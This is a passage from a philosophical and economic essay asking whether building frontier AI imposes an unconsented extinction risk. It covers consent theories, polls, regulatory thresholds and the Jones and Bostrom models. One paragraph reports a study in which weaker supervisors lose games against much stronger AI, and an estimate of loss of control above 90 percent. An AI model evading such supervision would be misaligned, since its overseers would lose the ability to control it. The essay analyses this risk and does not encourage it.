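The best-known demand for public agreement is a statement that the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025. The statement, which names no company, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK". He added that the institute had asked, and that people found it unacceptable. His remarks appear in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026).

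Aguirre's statement about "humanity" refers to a poll of 2,000 American adults, conducted between September 29 and October 5, 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 64 percent of them thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Max Tegmark went further, announcing that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted from 100 the 5 percent who support today's unregulated development, which would count anyone who wants mild regulation, or has no opinion, as an opponent of the race.

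Public buy-in is also a weaker condition than consent. A large majority could give it, and the people who voted no would face the same danger as everyone else. Reichstadter's complaint that nobody has a right to endanger *him* would still apply.

### The paralysis problem

In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick asks when people may forbid an act that might injure them but probably won't. He starts from strong rights that forbid anyone from invading another person's body or property without permission. It is unclear what these rights imply about a mere chance of injury.

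If every imposed risk required consent, it would be wrong to drive, light a stove in an apartment building or ride a bus with a cold. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem. It defeats the simplest form of the objection to Anthropic, that no one may ever expose others to danger without their agreement.

Nozick considers a compromise: allow risky acts as long as those who take the risks compensate anyone they injure. He sees two difficulties. Some acts frighten people who are never harmed, and compensating only the injured ignores that fear. Also, some people who take risks couldn't afford to pay. In such cases, he thinks society may forbid the act, but it might owe something to people the ban disadvantages. For instance, if it bars someone with epilepsy from driving, it should help with their taxi fares.

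Compensation is useless against a 10 percent chance that everyone dies, since nobody would be left to pay or receive it. It might fail in a smaller disaster too, because Anthropic warns in its own prospectus that the losses could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. Nozick's approach therefore favors a ban. His rule about taxi fares is unlikely to help the company, because it protects people who are barred from an ordinary activity that matters in nearly everyone's life, and training frontier AI is not such an activity.

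But Nozick doesn't settle how likely an injury must be before others may forbid the act. He suggests that the cutoff might be lower for worse injuries, and doubts that a theory of rights can set it in a principled way.

### A limit on the size of the risk

The obvious way to avoid the paralysis problem is to require consent only for large risks. Regulators do something similar. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which oversees industrial safety, has long treated a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death as the highest tolerable for members of the public exposed to a hazard for society's benefit.

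Amodei's estimate covers more than deaths, so Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent for extinction within a decade is better for this comparison. Taken as 10 percent, it comes to about 1 percent a year, roughly a hundred times the British limit. The annual risk of dying on American roads is much lower than 1 percent, at 1 in 8,500, based on about 40,000 deaths among some 340 million people.

The risk would fall within the limit only if Hubinger's estimate were about a hundred times too high. That is possible, and some well-informed people do put the chance of extinction that low. On their estimates, the threshold gives no reason to require anyone's permission. Anthropic can hardly make the same argument while Hubinger, who heads its alignment research, puts the risk so much higher.

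A defender can object that these figures cover the risk from the whole industry, not from one company. We judge a driver by the danger she herself adds to the roads, which is tiny. But an AI company's contribution need not be small. Suppose that Anthropic accounts for only a hundredth of Hubinger's 10 percent. Everyone on Earth would then face a 1 in 1,000 chance of death from Anthropic's work over ten years, close to the 1 in 850 chance that an American faces from all the country's traffic in the same period. This calculation does not apply if Anthropic lowers the total risk, as Amodei claims.

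A well-known weakness of thresholds is that a person can face hundreds of risks that are each below the limit but add up to something she would never have accepted. This is a concern for pollution and food additives, but much less so here, because the estimate is so far above any limit in common use.

### A fair exchange of risks

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson solves the paralysis problem differently. In a 2003 article and later in *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), he starts by granting everyone a right not to be put at risk by others, but the right can be overridden if the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A pedestrian has no complaint against careful drivers in general because she also drives, or at least eats food that arrives by truck. She and the drivers endanger one another, and all of them are better off than they would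 be without cars.

The risks from AI are much less reciprocal. A few thousand people build frontier models, and about eight billion would die if the worst happened. A rice farmer in Bangladesh poses no comparable danger to Anthropic's staff. But Hansson doesn't require that everyone impose the same risks on everyone else. A chemical plant may be acceptable to its neighbors if they share fairly in the wealth of the economy it belongs to. For AI to meet this standard, the farmer would have to benefit from it overall, in her own judgment, even after counting a 10 percent chance that it kills her and her children.

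She might gain more than a software engineer in California if AI cures the diseases that kill people in her village and the cures are cheap. But nothing guarantees her a share of the gains, and she has no influence over the terms, so Hansson's test currently counts against the companies. Unlike a threshold, the test also shows that an enforceable arrangement for sharing the gains, together with a much smaller risk, could change the verdict.

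### Comparing each person's prospects

Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if it violates rules that nobody could reasonably reject. To find such rules, they compare the objections individuals could raise. They don't add up many people's small gains to outweigh one person's large loss.

T. M. Scanlon, who developed the theory in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), saw that risk was a problem for it. If we allow air travel, a plane will someday fall on someone's house, and that person will lose far more than any traveler would have lost by taking the train. Scanlon did not want to give that person's objection less weight just because the accident was unlikely. He argued instead that people may go ahead with such activities if they take reasonable care, because banning them all would be a heavy burden on everyone.

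By this standard, the question is whether Anthropic takes enough care. It takes some, but how much care is reasonable depends on how bad an accident would be, and Hubinger has written that the company doesn't yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Without one, its other precautions would not amount to reasonable care in building superintelligence. On Scanlon's view, then, it would be wrong to build superintelligence before finding a method to align it, but building today's models might be acceptable if the danger from them is low.

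Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), defends a test that does take account of probability. In his example, doctors must choose between two vaccines for a million children who will otherwise die from a virus. The first is certain to save every child but leaves each with a paralyzed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death. About a thousand children will die if the doctors choose the second, but Frick thinks they should choose it because it gives every child better prospects, so they can justify the choice to each child in advance.

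To apply this to AI, suppose that someone has L years left to live without AI. Building it brings an immediate chance p of death, and otherwise adds x years to her life. (In reality the danger and the gains would both come later.) Her life expectancy doesn't fall as long as:

(1 − p)(L + x) ≥ L, or x ≥ pL / (1 − p)

If the risk is 10 percent, x must be at least a ninth of L. A girl with 72 years ahead of her would need eight extra years to break even, and a man with nine years left would need one. At 25 percent, she would need 24 extra years and he would need three. Amodei has written that AI might double the human lifespan, which would be more than enough for both of them. A gamble that looks outrageous could therefore pass Frick's test if the gains are as large as Amodei hopes and reach everyone.

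This result depends on comparing AI now with no AI ever. If ten more years of research would cut the risk to 2 percent, the girl could wait, get nearly all the gains and face a fifth of the danger. The man would probably be dead by then. Each has a serious objection to the policy that suits the other, and contractualists have to decide whose is stronger. Many would side with the girl, since the man has already had a long life and she might lose almost all of hers. But the case is not easy, and the answer depends on whether the delay would make AI safer.

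A 10 percent chance of death is equally bad for the girl whether it comes from a 10 percent chance that everybody dies or from the certainty that a random tenth of the population will die. Most people think the first is far worse, because nobody would survive to continue anything. Contractualists who look only at each living person's prospects can't easily explain why it is worse, so their tests probably understate what is wrong with risking extinction.

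### Wronged without being harmed

All this assumes that a risk can wrong somebody even if it never harms her, which isn't obvious. If AI turns out well, the girl will live a long and healthy life, and it may be hard to see what she could complain about.

John Oberdiek, a philosopher of law, answers this in *Imposing Risk* (2017). He argues that if someone hides traps in a field you might cross, they have done something to you even if you happen to take another route, because crossing the field safely is no longer one of your options. Imposing a risk narrows the choices around which a person can plan her life, and so limits her autonomy, even if she is never hurt.

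No one could avoid an AI catastrophe by choosing differently. A couple deciding whether to have a child, or a student starting ten years of medical training, can no longer make that plan without the added danger, and moving to another country doesn't help. If Hubinger is right about the odds, Oberdiek's account implies that AI developers are already limiting everyone's choices, including those of people who have never heard of Anthropic.

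One might object that if AI is harmless, there were never any traps, and the girl could always have crossed the field, even if she believed otherwise or never thought about it. One reply is that people can only plan with the evidence they have. Someone who hides real traps and someone who credibly announces that there may be traps both deprive those who listen of a safe path. This reply works better for people who know about the warnings than for those who don't.

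Oberdiek also does not think that every risk wrongs somebody, and he uses contractualism to separate the justified risks from the rest. So his account explains why the girl has a complaint even in a happy future, but whether the complaint succeeds depends on the same comparison of prospects as before.

### What the polls measure

None of these tests depends on what people actually think. But the objection would be much weaker if many people had agreed to the risk. The only broad evidence on whether they have comes from opinion polls, nearly all of them American.

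*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. Respondents could describe the pace of AI as "too fast", "about right" or "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). In the second major poll of that autumn, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll asked directly about survival. Similar questions appear in *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) and *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026).

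| Poll | When | Whom it asked | About what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC (Labow) | September 24–28, 2026 | 2,140 US adults, margin of error 2.9 points | Pace of AI development in the US | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released September 30, 2026 | US adults | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very and 35% somewhat concerned, 25% not so or not at all |
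| Pew Research Center | February 17–23, 2026 | US adults | Pace at which AI is advancing | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| The Argument (Jain) | May 29–June 3, 2026 | 3,008 registered US voters | Whether AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% likely |

Pew and AP-NORC found nearly the same share of people who think AI is moving too fast, although Pew's results include people who weren't sure. This suggests that opinion is fairly settled. Majorities of both parties held this view in the AP-NORC survey, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans.

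It is less clear what the opinion is about. Ortutay and Sanders spoke to Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who pictures driverless trucks running on Interstate 35 day and night. He may well think AI is developing too fast, but he is afraid for his job. Quinnipiac's wording concerns survival, but it is easy to agree with. Someone who sees a 1 percent chance of extinction could reasonably be "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" cause it. When the same pollsters asked which was more worrying, 52 percent chose people using AI to do harm, and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own.

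People also give up nothing by answering a poll. In Jain's poll, 25% of voters thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity yet didn't rank it among their two most important issues. According to the headline, they don't care. But they may have doubted that politicians could do anything, or given an answer they had never thought through.

For these reasons alone, a poll would be a poor substitute for consent. But even a perfect poll would not count as consent or refusal, because a person consents by giving someone permission, such as by saying yes or signing a form, to do something that would otherwise wrong her. Telling AP-NORC that the pace was "about right" did not give Anthropic permission to endanger the respondent, and answering "too fast" did not withdraw it. Nor could 2,140 people have consented for the rest of the country. If the objection is that each person has a right to refuse,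 then even 99 percent support would leave the other 1 percent exposed to the risk against their will.

Polls are better evidence of what people would probably say if asked. They make it hard to claim that the American public has quietly accepted the risk, but they don't support Reichstadter either. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47 percent preferred to slow down. Slowing down is closer to what Amodei now recommends than to what the street protesters wanted.

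### Would people agree if asked?

A defender may accept that nobody has consented but argue that people would consent if they understood what AI could do for them. A surgeon operates on an unconscious accident victim without asking because almost anyone in that position would say yes. On this argument, everyone alive today will die, and AI offers the best chance of postponing their deaths.

The surgeon's excuse applies only if the patient is unconscious. If he is awake, she has to ask him, however sure she is of the answer. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the general point in the 1970s when he wrote that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. The fact that people would agree to a policy may show that it is good for them, but it doesn't mean they have given anyone permission to carry it out.

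They also probably would not agree. In the Quinnipiac survey, 81 percent put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation and 14 percent put innovation first, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). More people expected AI to do harm than good in their own daily lives. They may underestimate the benefits, so a fair test of consent would inform them first. It would also let them choose AI that arrives later and more safely. Someone with terminal cancer might accept a 10 percent risk today, but a healthy parent of small children would probably prefer to wait.

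### Permission from elected governments

Democracies impose risks on people who object to them all the time. If an elected government licenses a nuclear power station, a neighbor who voted against it has to put up with it, and few would say that the operator wrongs her by switching it on. Similarly, American law allows Anthropic to train its models. The government has also taken a position on the matter. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has pushed back against slowing AI down because he fears that China would gain an advantage.

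This defense is better than critics usually admit, and Russell partly concedes it. He blames governments for allowing the gamble, which implies that they had the power to decide. If they decided badly, much of the fault is theirs.

But the government inspects a power station before licensing it and can revoke the license. No American official has examined a 10 percent chance of extinction and approved it, and neither have voters. Only 6 percent of those in Jain's poll counted AI among their two main issues, and in the AP-NORC survey 39 percent trusted neither party to handle it well. Americans also make up only about 4 percent of the world's population. Their government can accept risks on their behalf, but it would have no authority to accept this one for people in Nigeria or Brazil even if every American voter had studied the question and said yes.

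Amodei has never claimed such authority. When Anderson Cooper asked him on *60 Minutes* in November 2025 who had elected him and Sam Altman, he answered that no one had. He said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and people making these decisions, and gave this as a reason for regulating AI.

That comes close to admitting the charge's third premise, that people have not agreed. He deserves credit for saying so on national television, but his discomfort doesn't change who decides. A trustee who thinks he has too much control over other people's money should at least avoid risky investments until somebody is supervising him. Amodei would reply that other trustees with fewer scruples would make the same investments anyway. If true, that may excuse him, but it doesn't mean that anyone has agreed.

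### The people whom delay would kill

One reply to the objection is that if building AI exposes people to danger without their consent, so does refusing to build it. Patients are dying now of diseases that AI might help cure, and no one has asked them whether they are willing to wait.

A company that trains a dangerous model creates a threat to people who might otherwise have been safe, while one that declines to train it leaves them with the diseases they already had. We don't usually think that a drug company needs its patients' consent to abandon a project, even if some of them will die as a result, but it does need their consent to test a drug on them. On this view, we need people's consent for what we do to them, but not for withholding help.

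Unlike a company that stopped developing AI, a government that banned it would be using force to keep a possible cure from people who wanted it, and would owe them a justification. Signatories of the superintelligence statement say that patients would lose little. In Hardin's account, Aguirre and the actor Stephen Fry both argue that people can have the benefits without superintelligence, and other supporters recommend controllable tools built for particular medical problems. But if curing the hardest diseases takes a system as general as the one Amodei describes, people would die because of a ban.

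Many philosophers also reject the distinction between harming people and failing to save them. For them, a death from delaying AI counts as much as a death from an AI catastrophe, so they would compare the total deaths from each and give consent no weight.

### No way to ask humanity

The last reply is that getting everyone's consent is impossible in practice, because no institution can ask eight billion people and some of them will always say no. A defender may argue that nobody can have a duty to do something impossible.

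But if Anthropic can't get consent for an act that requires it, it can refrain from the act. Medical researchers already work under this rule. Young children can't give informed consent, so American regulations require a parent's agreement and generally limit a study to minimal risk, unless the child stands to benefit directly. A defender might invoke that exception, since everyone could benefit from AI. Even then, somebody who is responsible for the child, and doesn't work for the researchers, has to agree.

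Unanimous consent is impossible, so requiring it would mean that nobody could ever build superintelligence. The demand for public buy-in is more reasonable, and governments have met something like it before. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, partly because the fallout was reaching people who had nothing to do with the tests. Each government represented its own population, however imperfectly, without a world referendum, and most other countries later joined the treaty. The negotiations took about five years, longer than Amodei expects the world to have before powerful AI arrives.

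Consulting a small group of people is quick and cheap. In 2023 Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for an AI model's behavior, and Anthropic then trained a model on the results. It did not ask the participants whether it should go on to build more powerful models.

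## The objection from expected harm

A critic can set consent aside and still object that building AI is a bad gamble. Governments expose people to risks they never agreed to, and most of us accept this when the benefits are large enough. The objection from expected harm is that the benefits of AI are not large enough, because a modest chance of killing everyone, multiplied by the number of people alive, comes to far too many expected deaths.

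### The expected number of deaths

About 8.3 billion people are alive today. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills all of them within a decade above 10 percent. Taken as exactly 10 percent, that gives:

0.10 × 8.3 billion = 830 million expected deaths

This figure is an average over two outcomes, one in which AI kills everybody and one in which it kills nobody. The philosopher Nick Bostrom writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that about 170,000 people die every day from all causes. That is 62 million a year, so the expected deaths from the gamble equal more than 13 years of deaths worldwide.

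The sum leaves out everyone who would have been born later. About 130 million babies are born each year. If that continued for only another thousand years, extinction now would prevent 130 billion lives, and a 10 percent chance of extinction would prevent 13 billion in expectation. Philosophers disagree about whether it is bad for someone never to exist, so the critic's argument is easier to defend if it relies on the 830 million expected deaths.

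The same multiplication with Amodei's 25 percent gives about two billion deaths, but this would be a mistake. His figure is the chance that things go "really, really badly", which includes outcomes that many or all people would survive. To get a number of deaths from it, we would also need s, the average share of humanity that dies when things go badly:

expected deaths = 0.25 × s × 8.3 billion

If s is 40 percent, the expected death toll is again 830 million. If most of the bad outcomes are tyrannies and s is 1 percent, it is about 21 million, close to the death toll of the First World War. Amodei has never given a value for s, and deaths would be a poor measure of the harm done by a lasting tyranny.

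All these figures are also for the total risk from AI, so a critic can't charge the whole 830 million to Anthropic.

### What aviation and nuclear regulators accept

Axios wrote that almost nobody would tolerate a 10 percent risk from "a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor". American regulators have quantified the risk they will tolerate from two of the three.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) classes a failure as catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the airplane. Under *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance for manufacturers, each such failure should have a probability on the order of one in a billion or less per flight hour, and must not result from a single fault. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the one-in-a-billion figure comes from a target of less than one accident per 10 million hours from all of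 an aircraft's systems together. A large aircraft has perhaps 100 possible failures that could cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set its goals as a share of the risks people already face. For an average person living near a nuclear plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. The plant's contribution to cancer deaths nearby should be at most 0.1 percent of cancer deaths from all other causes. These goals were never a regulation, but they influenced later regulations.

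To compare these standards with Hubinger's estimate, we convert them all to one person's chance of dying in a year. For the table, we assume that a passenger flies 100 hours a year and dies if the plane has a catastrophic failure. We also assume that about 200,000 of 340 million Americans die in accidents each year and 600,000 die of cancer.

| Source of risk | Limit or estimate | Chance of death per year | How many times higher Hubinger's estimate is |
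|---|---|---|---|
| All aircraft systems (International Federation of Airworthiness) | 1 in 10 million per flight hour | 1 in 100,000 | About 1,000 |
| Cancer from a nuclear plant (NRC) | 0.1% of other cancer risk | 1 in 570,000 | About 6,000 |
| Prompt death in a reactor accident (NRC) | 0.1% of other accident risk | 1 in 1.7 million | About 18,000 |
| Extinction from AI (Hubinger) | 10% in ten years | 1 in 95 | – |

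Much of the difference from aviation is due to the length of exposure. Nobody flies all year, but if Hubinger is right, everyone is exposed to the danger from AI day and night. His estimate comes to about 1.2 in a million per hour, which is only 12 times the aviation target.

The comparison is also weak because aircraft engineers can work from the measured failure rates of parts and long experience with similar planes, whereas Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate with no such record behind it. Even in aviation, the FAA generally considers a calculation insufficient on its own, and also wants engineering judgment and a justification for the assumptions and data.

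Airlines also learn from each crash, whereas extinction would leave nobody to learn from it. In this respect, the table makes AI look better than it should.

In another respect it is too harsh. Regulators can demand very safe planes because manufacturers know how to build them at a price passengers will pay. But people with advanced cancer take drugs far more dangerous than any airliner, because the disease is more dangerous still. Whether AI is more like a plane or a cancer drug depends on what will happen to people without it.

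### A calculation before the test

Max Tegmark, the physicist who accused Anthropic of recklessness before its share sale, wants AI companies to calculate their chance of losing control before they build superintelligence. He takes the first atomic test, in July 1945, as his precedent. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million. Hubinger's estimate of 10 percent is more than 30,000 times that threshold.

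In 2025 Tegmark and three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology defined the "Compton constant" as the probability that a race to build human-level AI ends in loss of control. They tested a popular plan for controlling AI, in which weaker systems supervise stronger ones, by modeling supervision as a game between unequal players. In the most favorable of their four games, a debate, the supervisor won only about half the time against a much stronger system. Tegmark put the Compton constant above 90 percent.

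The physicists could calculate how much energy burning air would release and how much it would lose as radiation, and they found that the losses would be greater. Hans Bethe, who worked on the problem, later insisted that ignition was impossible, which makes it doubtful that anybody ever calculated odds of three in a million. AI developers have no comparable theory, and Tegmark's 90 percent is reliable only to the extent that his games resemble the real situation.

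His proposal would still be useful if companies had to publish their reasoning. Outsiders could then check the calculation line by line and argue about the assumption that contributes most of the risk, whereas they can only believe or disbelieve a bare figure like "more than 10 percent."

### Longer lives in exchange for the risk

The main reply to the objection is that it includes the people AI might kill but not those it might save. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. If he is right, never building it would also lead to a great many deaths.

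Suppose a person has 40 years left to live, but would have 80 if AI succeeds and none if it fails. By the break-even rule from Frick's test, building AI raises her life expectancy if the risk of death is below 50 percent. At 10 percent she can expect 72 more years, so a gamble with 830 million expected deaths still greatly raises the average person's life expectancy.

She may not value the extra years as highly as the first 40, however. Most people would refuse a coin flip between dying today and doubling the time they have left. If each extra year counts for only a fraction w of an ordinary one, the highest risk worth taking is:

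p = 1 − 40 / (40 + 40w)

This is 33 percent when w is a half, 20 percent when w is a quarter, and about 9 percent when w is a tenth. Hubinger's estimate is too high only in the last case.

The extra 40 years are also a generous assumption. Amodei's forecast about diseases does not include a doubling of the human lifespan, which he has treated as a further possibility. Most people saved from cancer at 75 die of something else soon after, so curing every cancer would add only about three years to American life expectancy. If cures for all the major diseases, without any treatment for aging, added ten years, a person with 40 years left who fully valued the added years should accept a risk of up to 20 percent.

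The cures may not come that soon, either. Amodei forecasts 5 to 10 years, but his company would sell the technology. Bostrom, who favors building superintelligence, thinks AI just short of it is unlikely to reduce death rates quickly, since new treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world.

Counting future people changes the result more than any of this. Suppose later generations would live F years for each person alive today, and AI would lengthen only the lives of people alive today. The highest acceptable risk is then 40 / (80 + F). If F is zero, the limit is again 50 percent. If F is 8,000, it is about half of 1 percent, and reaching that F takes only a hundred more generations of the present size, with each person living 80 years.

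If AI would double the lives of all those later generations too, the limit goes back up to 50 percent, because never building AI would deprive them of half the years they could have had. But this assumes that the only alternative to building AI now is never building it, and people born in 2100 would gain just as much from AI built in 2040 as from AI built in 2028.

### Jones's growth-versus-extinction model

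In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asked how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. He valued a year of life in the United States at roughly $250,000, about six times what an average person consumes in a year. In his first model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of killing everyone. At the start, the expected loss is 1 percent of the value of a year of life, or 6 percent of a year's consumption. That is less than the 10 percent gain, so people should use the AI. If the risk is 2 percent a year, the expected loss is 12 percent and they should never start.

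As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable to them and another 10 percent of income matters less. They should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. How soon this happens depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra income loses its value. If γ is 1, people should keep using it for 40 years, by which time they would be 55 times richer and would have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 percent richer and would have run a 4 percent risk.

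Jones admits that his yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent are "completely made up". His second model doesn't need them, because he uses it to calculate the largest one-time risk of extinction worth taking. He assumes that without AI, consumption grows 2 percent a year and people live 100 years on average. With AI, growth rises to 10 percent or, in an extreme version, consumption immediately becomes infinite. AI may also double life expectancy to 200 years.

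| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and doubled lifespan | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and doubled lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Each percentage is the highest risk worth taking. Jones finds the top row unappealing, because at a γ of 1 or less people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite wealth. He notes that much of the economic literature uses values above 1. In the lower rows, even infinite consumption wouldn't justify a 10 percent risk, because more consumption adds little for a person who already has everything she wants. But doubling the lifespan would easily justify that risk. The economic case for taking a risk as large as Hubinger's therefore depends almost entirely on medicine that extends life.

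People's answers should also depend on their circumstances. A very poor person gains more from each extra dollar and might reasonably accept a risk that a rich person would refuse. The people now making the decision are among the richest in the world, so by this reasoning they should be unusually cautious with their own lives.

Jones also tried giving more weight to the future. With infinite consumption, an unchanged lifespan and a γ of 2, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. With a doubled lifespan, it rose from 30 to 91 percent, because all later generations would live longer too. This again assumes that whoever doesn't get AI now will never get it.

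He acknowledges two important omissions. Safety research might lower the risk, in which case it could be best to wait until the risk stops falling. His model also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, although many people feel that extinction is worse. Giving extinction that extra weight would lower the acceptable risks.

In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Houlden (2024) addressed the first omission by adding the option of a pause to Jones's model. In August 2025 he corrected an error in the code behind his table of best pauses, and after the correction some pause was worthwhile in certain cases. Such a mistake is easy to fix, but it shows how much the results of these models depend on details that a reader of the conclusions would never see.

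### Bostrom's case for surgery

Bostrom goes much further than Jones. He thinks the comparison with Russian roulette, which Stuart Russell and others favor, is wrong because a person who declines to play roulette is safe. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who may die during an operation but will certainly die without it.

His first model is the simple case above with a much larger benefit. It assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly chance of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it would then raise life expectancy at any risk of extinction below 97 percent. If people got only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33 percent.

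He then lets people wait while researchers make AI safer. Rearranged, his formula for the best launch date says to launch once the risk p has fallen to:

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful one, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. Waiting a little longer makes the launch safer, but some people die in the meantime who would have lived for centuries. At this value of p, the two effects balance. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times, among others:

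| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 6.8 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8.1 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting is pointless if progress is very slow, and it doesn't take long if progress is very fast. With Hubinger's 10 percent as the starting risk, the same formula implies that people should launch at once if the risk falls 10 percent a year. If it halves every year, they should wait about 19 months and launch at a risk of 3.4 percent.

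Bostrom overstates the harm of waiting by assuming too high a death rate. He sets it at 1 in 40 a year, or 2.5 percent, to match a remaining life expectancy of 40 years. But people die mostly in old age, and his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75 percent of the population a year. At that rate, with the risk of catastrophe falling 10 percent a year, the risk at which launching becomes better than waiting drops from 19 percent to 6 percent. Someone who starts from Hubinger's estimate should then wait four or five years instead of launching immediately.

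Other versions of his model give less weight to distant years or to extra years of life, and most of these lead to somewhat longer waits. But he reduces the weight of extra years only mildly. Before any discounting of the future, a person with 40 years left should still accept a coin flip between dying immediately and living about 102 more years, which I suspect few people would do.

Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once superintelligence exists and researchers can study the actual system. He therefore recommends moving quickly until then and pausing briefly before deploying it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from speed, so giving extra weight to people who are badly off shortens the optimal delay.

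### Replies to Bostrom

Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was dismayed by this, because Bostrom's earlier work stressed the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Bostrom states the restriction and leaves the other perspective for later work. Häggström calls this a deniability clause, since Bostrom can always say the conclusions aren't his own recommendations. Häggström also faults Bostrom's paper for not mentioning consent. He would ask for agreement from at least a solid majority of the world's population.

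Several readers made a related objection in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, saying that people alive today care about more than how long and how pleasantly they live. They also want their children to have good lives and don't want the world to end. One reader pointed out that in the surgery comparison, a planner decides when to operate and nobody asks the patient what she wants. Bostrom answered that he wouldn't defend his narrow standpoint as the correct one, but thought it was worth working out because it might be part of a more complete view. He added that in practice voters and governments give little weight to people who may live thousands of years from now.

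Bostrom is right about how governments behave, but the readers' point still holds. Someone can care little about the year 5000 and still think it would be a disaster if no people were alive then. Bostrom's calculation leaves that out, so his 97 percent figure is only about life expectancy and shouldn't guide policy. He says himself that the analysis doesn't support particular policies.

Another reader noted that AI might do something worse than kill people, for example by letting a few powerful men keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom values failure at zero years of life in his models, and such a future would be worth less than zero. If failure is as bad for the person with 40 years left, or 80 if AI succeeds, as 80 good years are good, she should accept a risk of at most 25 percent rather than 50. This matters particularly for Amodei's estimate, because lasting tyranny is one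 of the disasters he worries about.

A third complaint was that Bostrom hardly considers other ways of extending life. Ordinary medical research, perhaps with the help of narrower AI, might slow aging in the next few decades. Bostrom agreed that such progress would be a reason to wait longer. His paper says that if people became confident the rate of aging would drop 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to put off superintelligence for 50 years. Progress on aging has been slow so far, and he considers such a drop more plausible if superintelligence is still decades away.

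### Now, later or never

Almost all the high numbers in this debate come from comparing AI now with no AI ever. A delay gives people a third choice, which may be better than both. For the person with 40 years left, suppose that two more years of safety research would halve a 10 percent risk, and that she has a 1.5 percent chance of dying while she waits:

- never building gives her 40 expected years;
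- building now gives her 0.90 × 80 = 72;
- building in two years gives her about 0.985 × 0.95 × 80 = 75.

The gain is small for her because her death during the wait counts as a complete loss. Future people would lose almost nothing from a two-year delay, and they would be more likely to exist.

The same comparison works for the whole population. One percentage point of extinction risk equals 83 million expected deaths, as many people as now die in 16 months. A 16-month delay therefore saves lives overall if it lowers the risk by more than one point. This assumes, unrealistically, that AI would prevent every death from the day it launched. If AI's medical advances prevented only some deaths in its first years, a smaller reduction in risk would be enough.

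In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) compared the risk of launching AGI with the other dangers humanity faces while it waits, such as war and pandemics. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. But he also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even higher risks, because they will die anyway, whereas humanity can wait. An elderly executive might therefore favor an earlier launch than would be best for humanity, even if everyone agreed on the facts.

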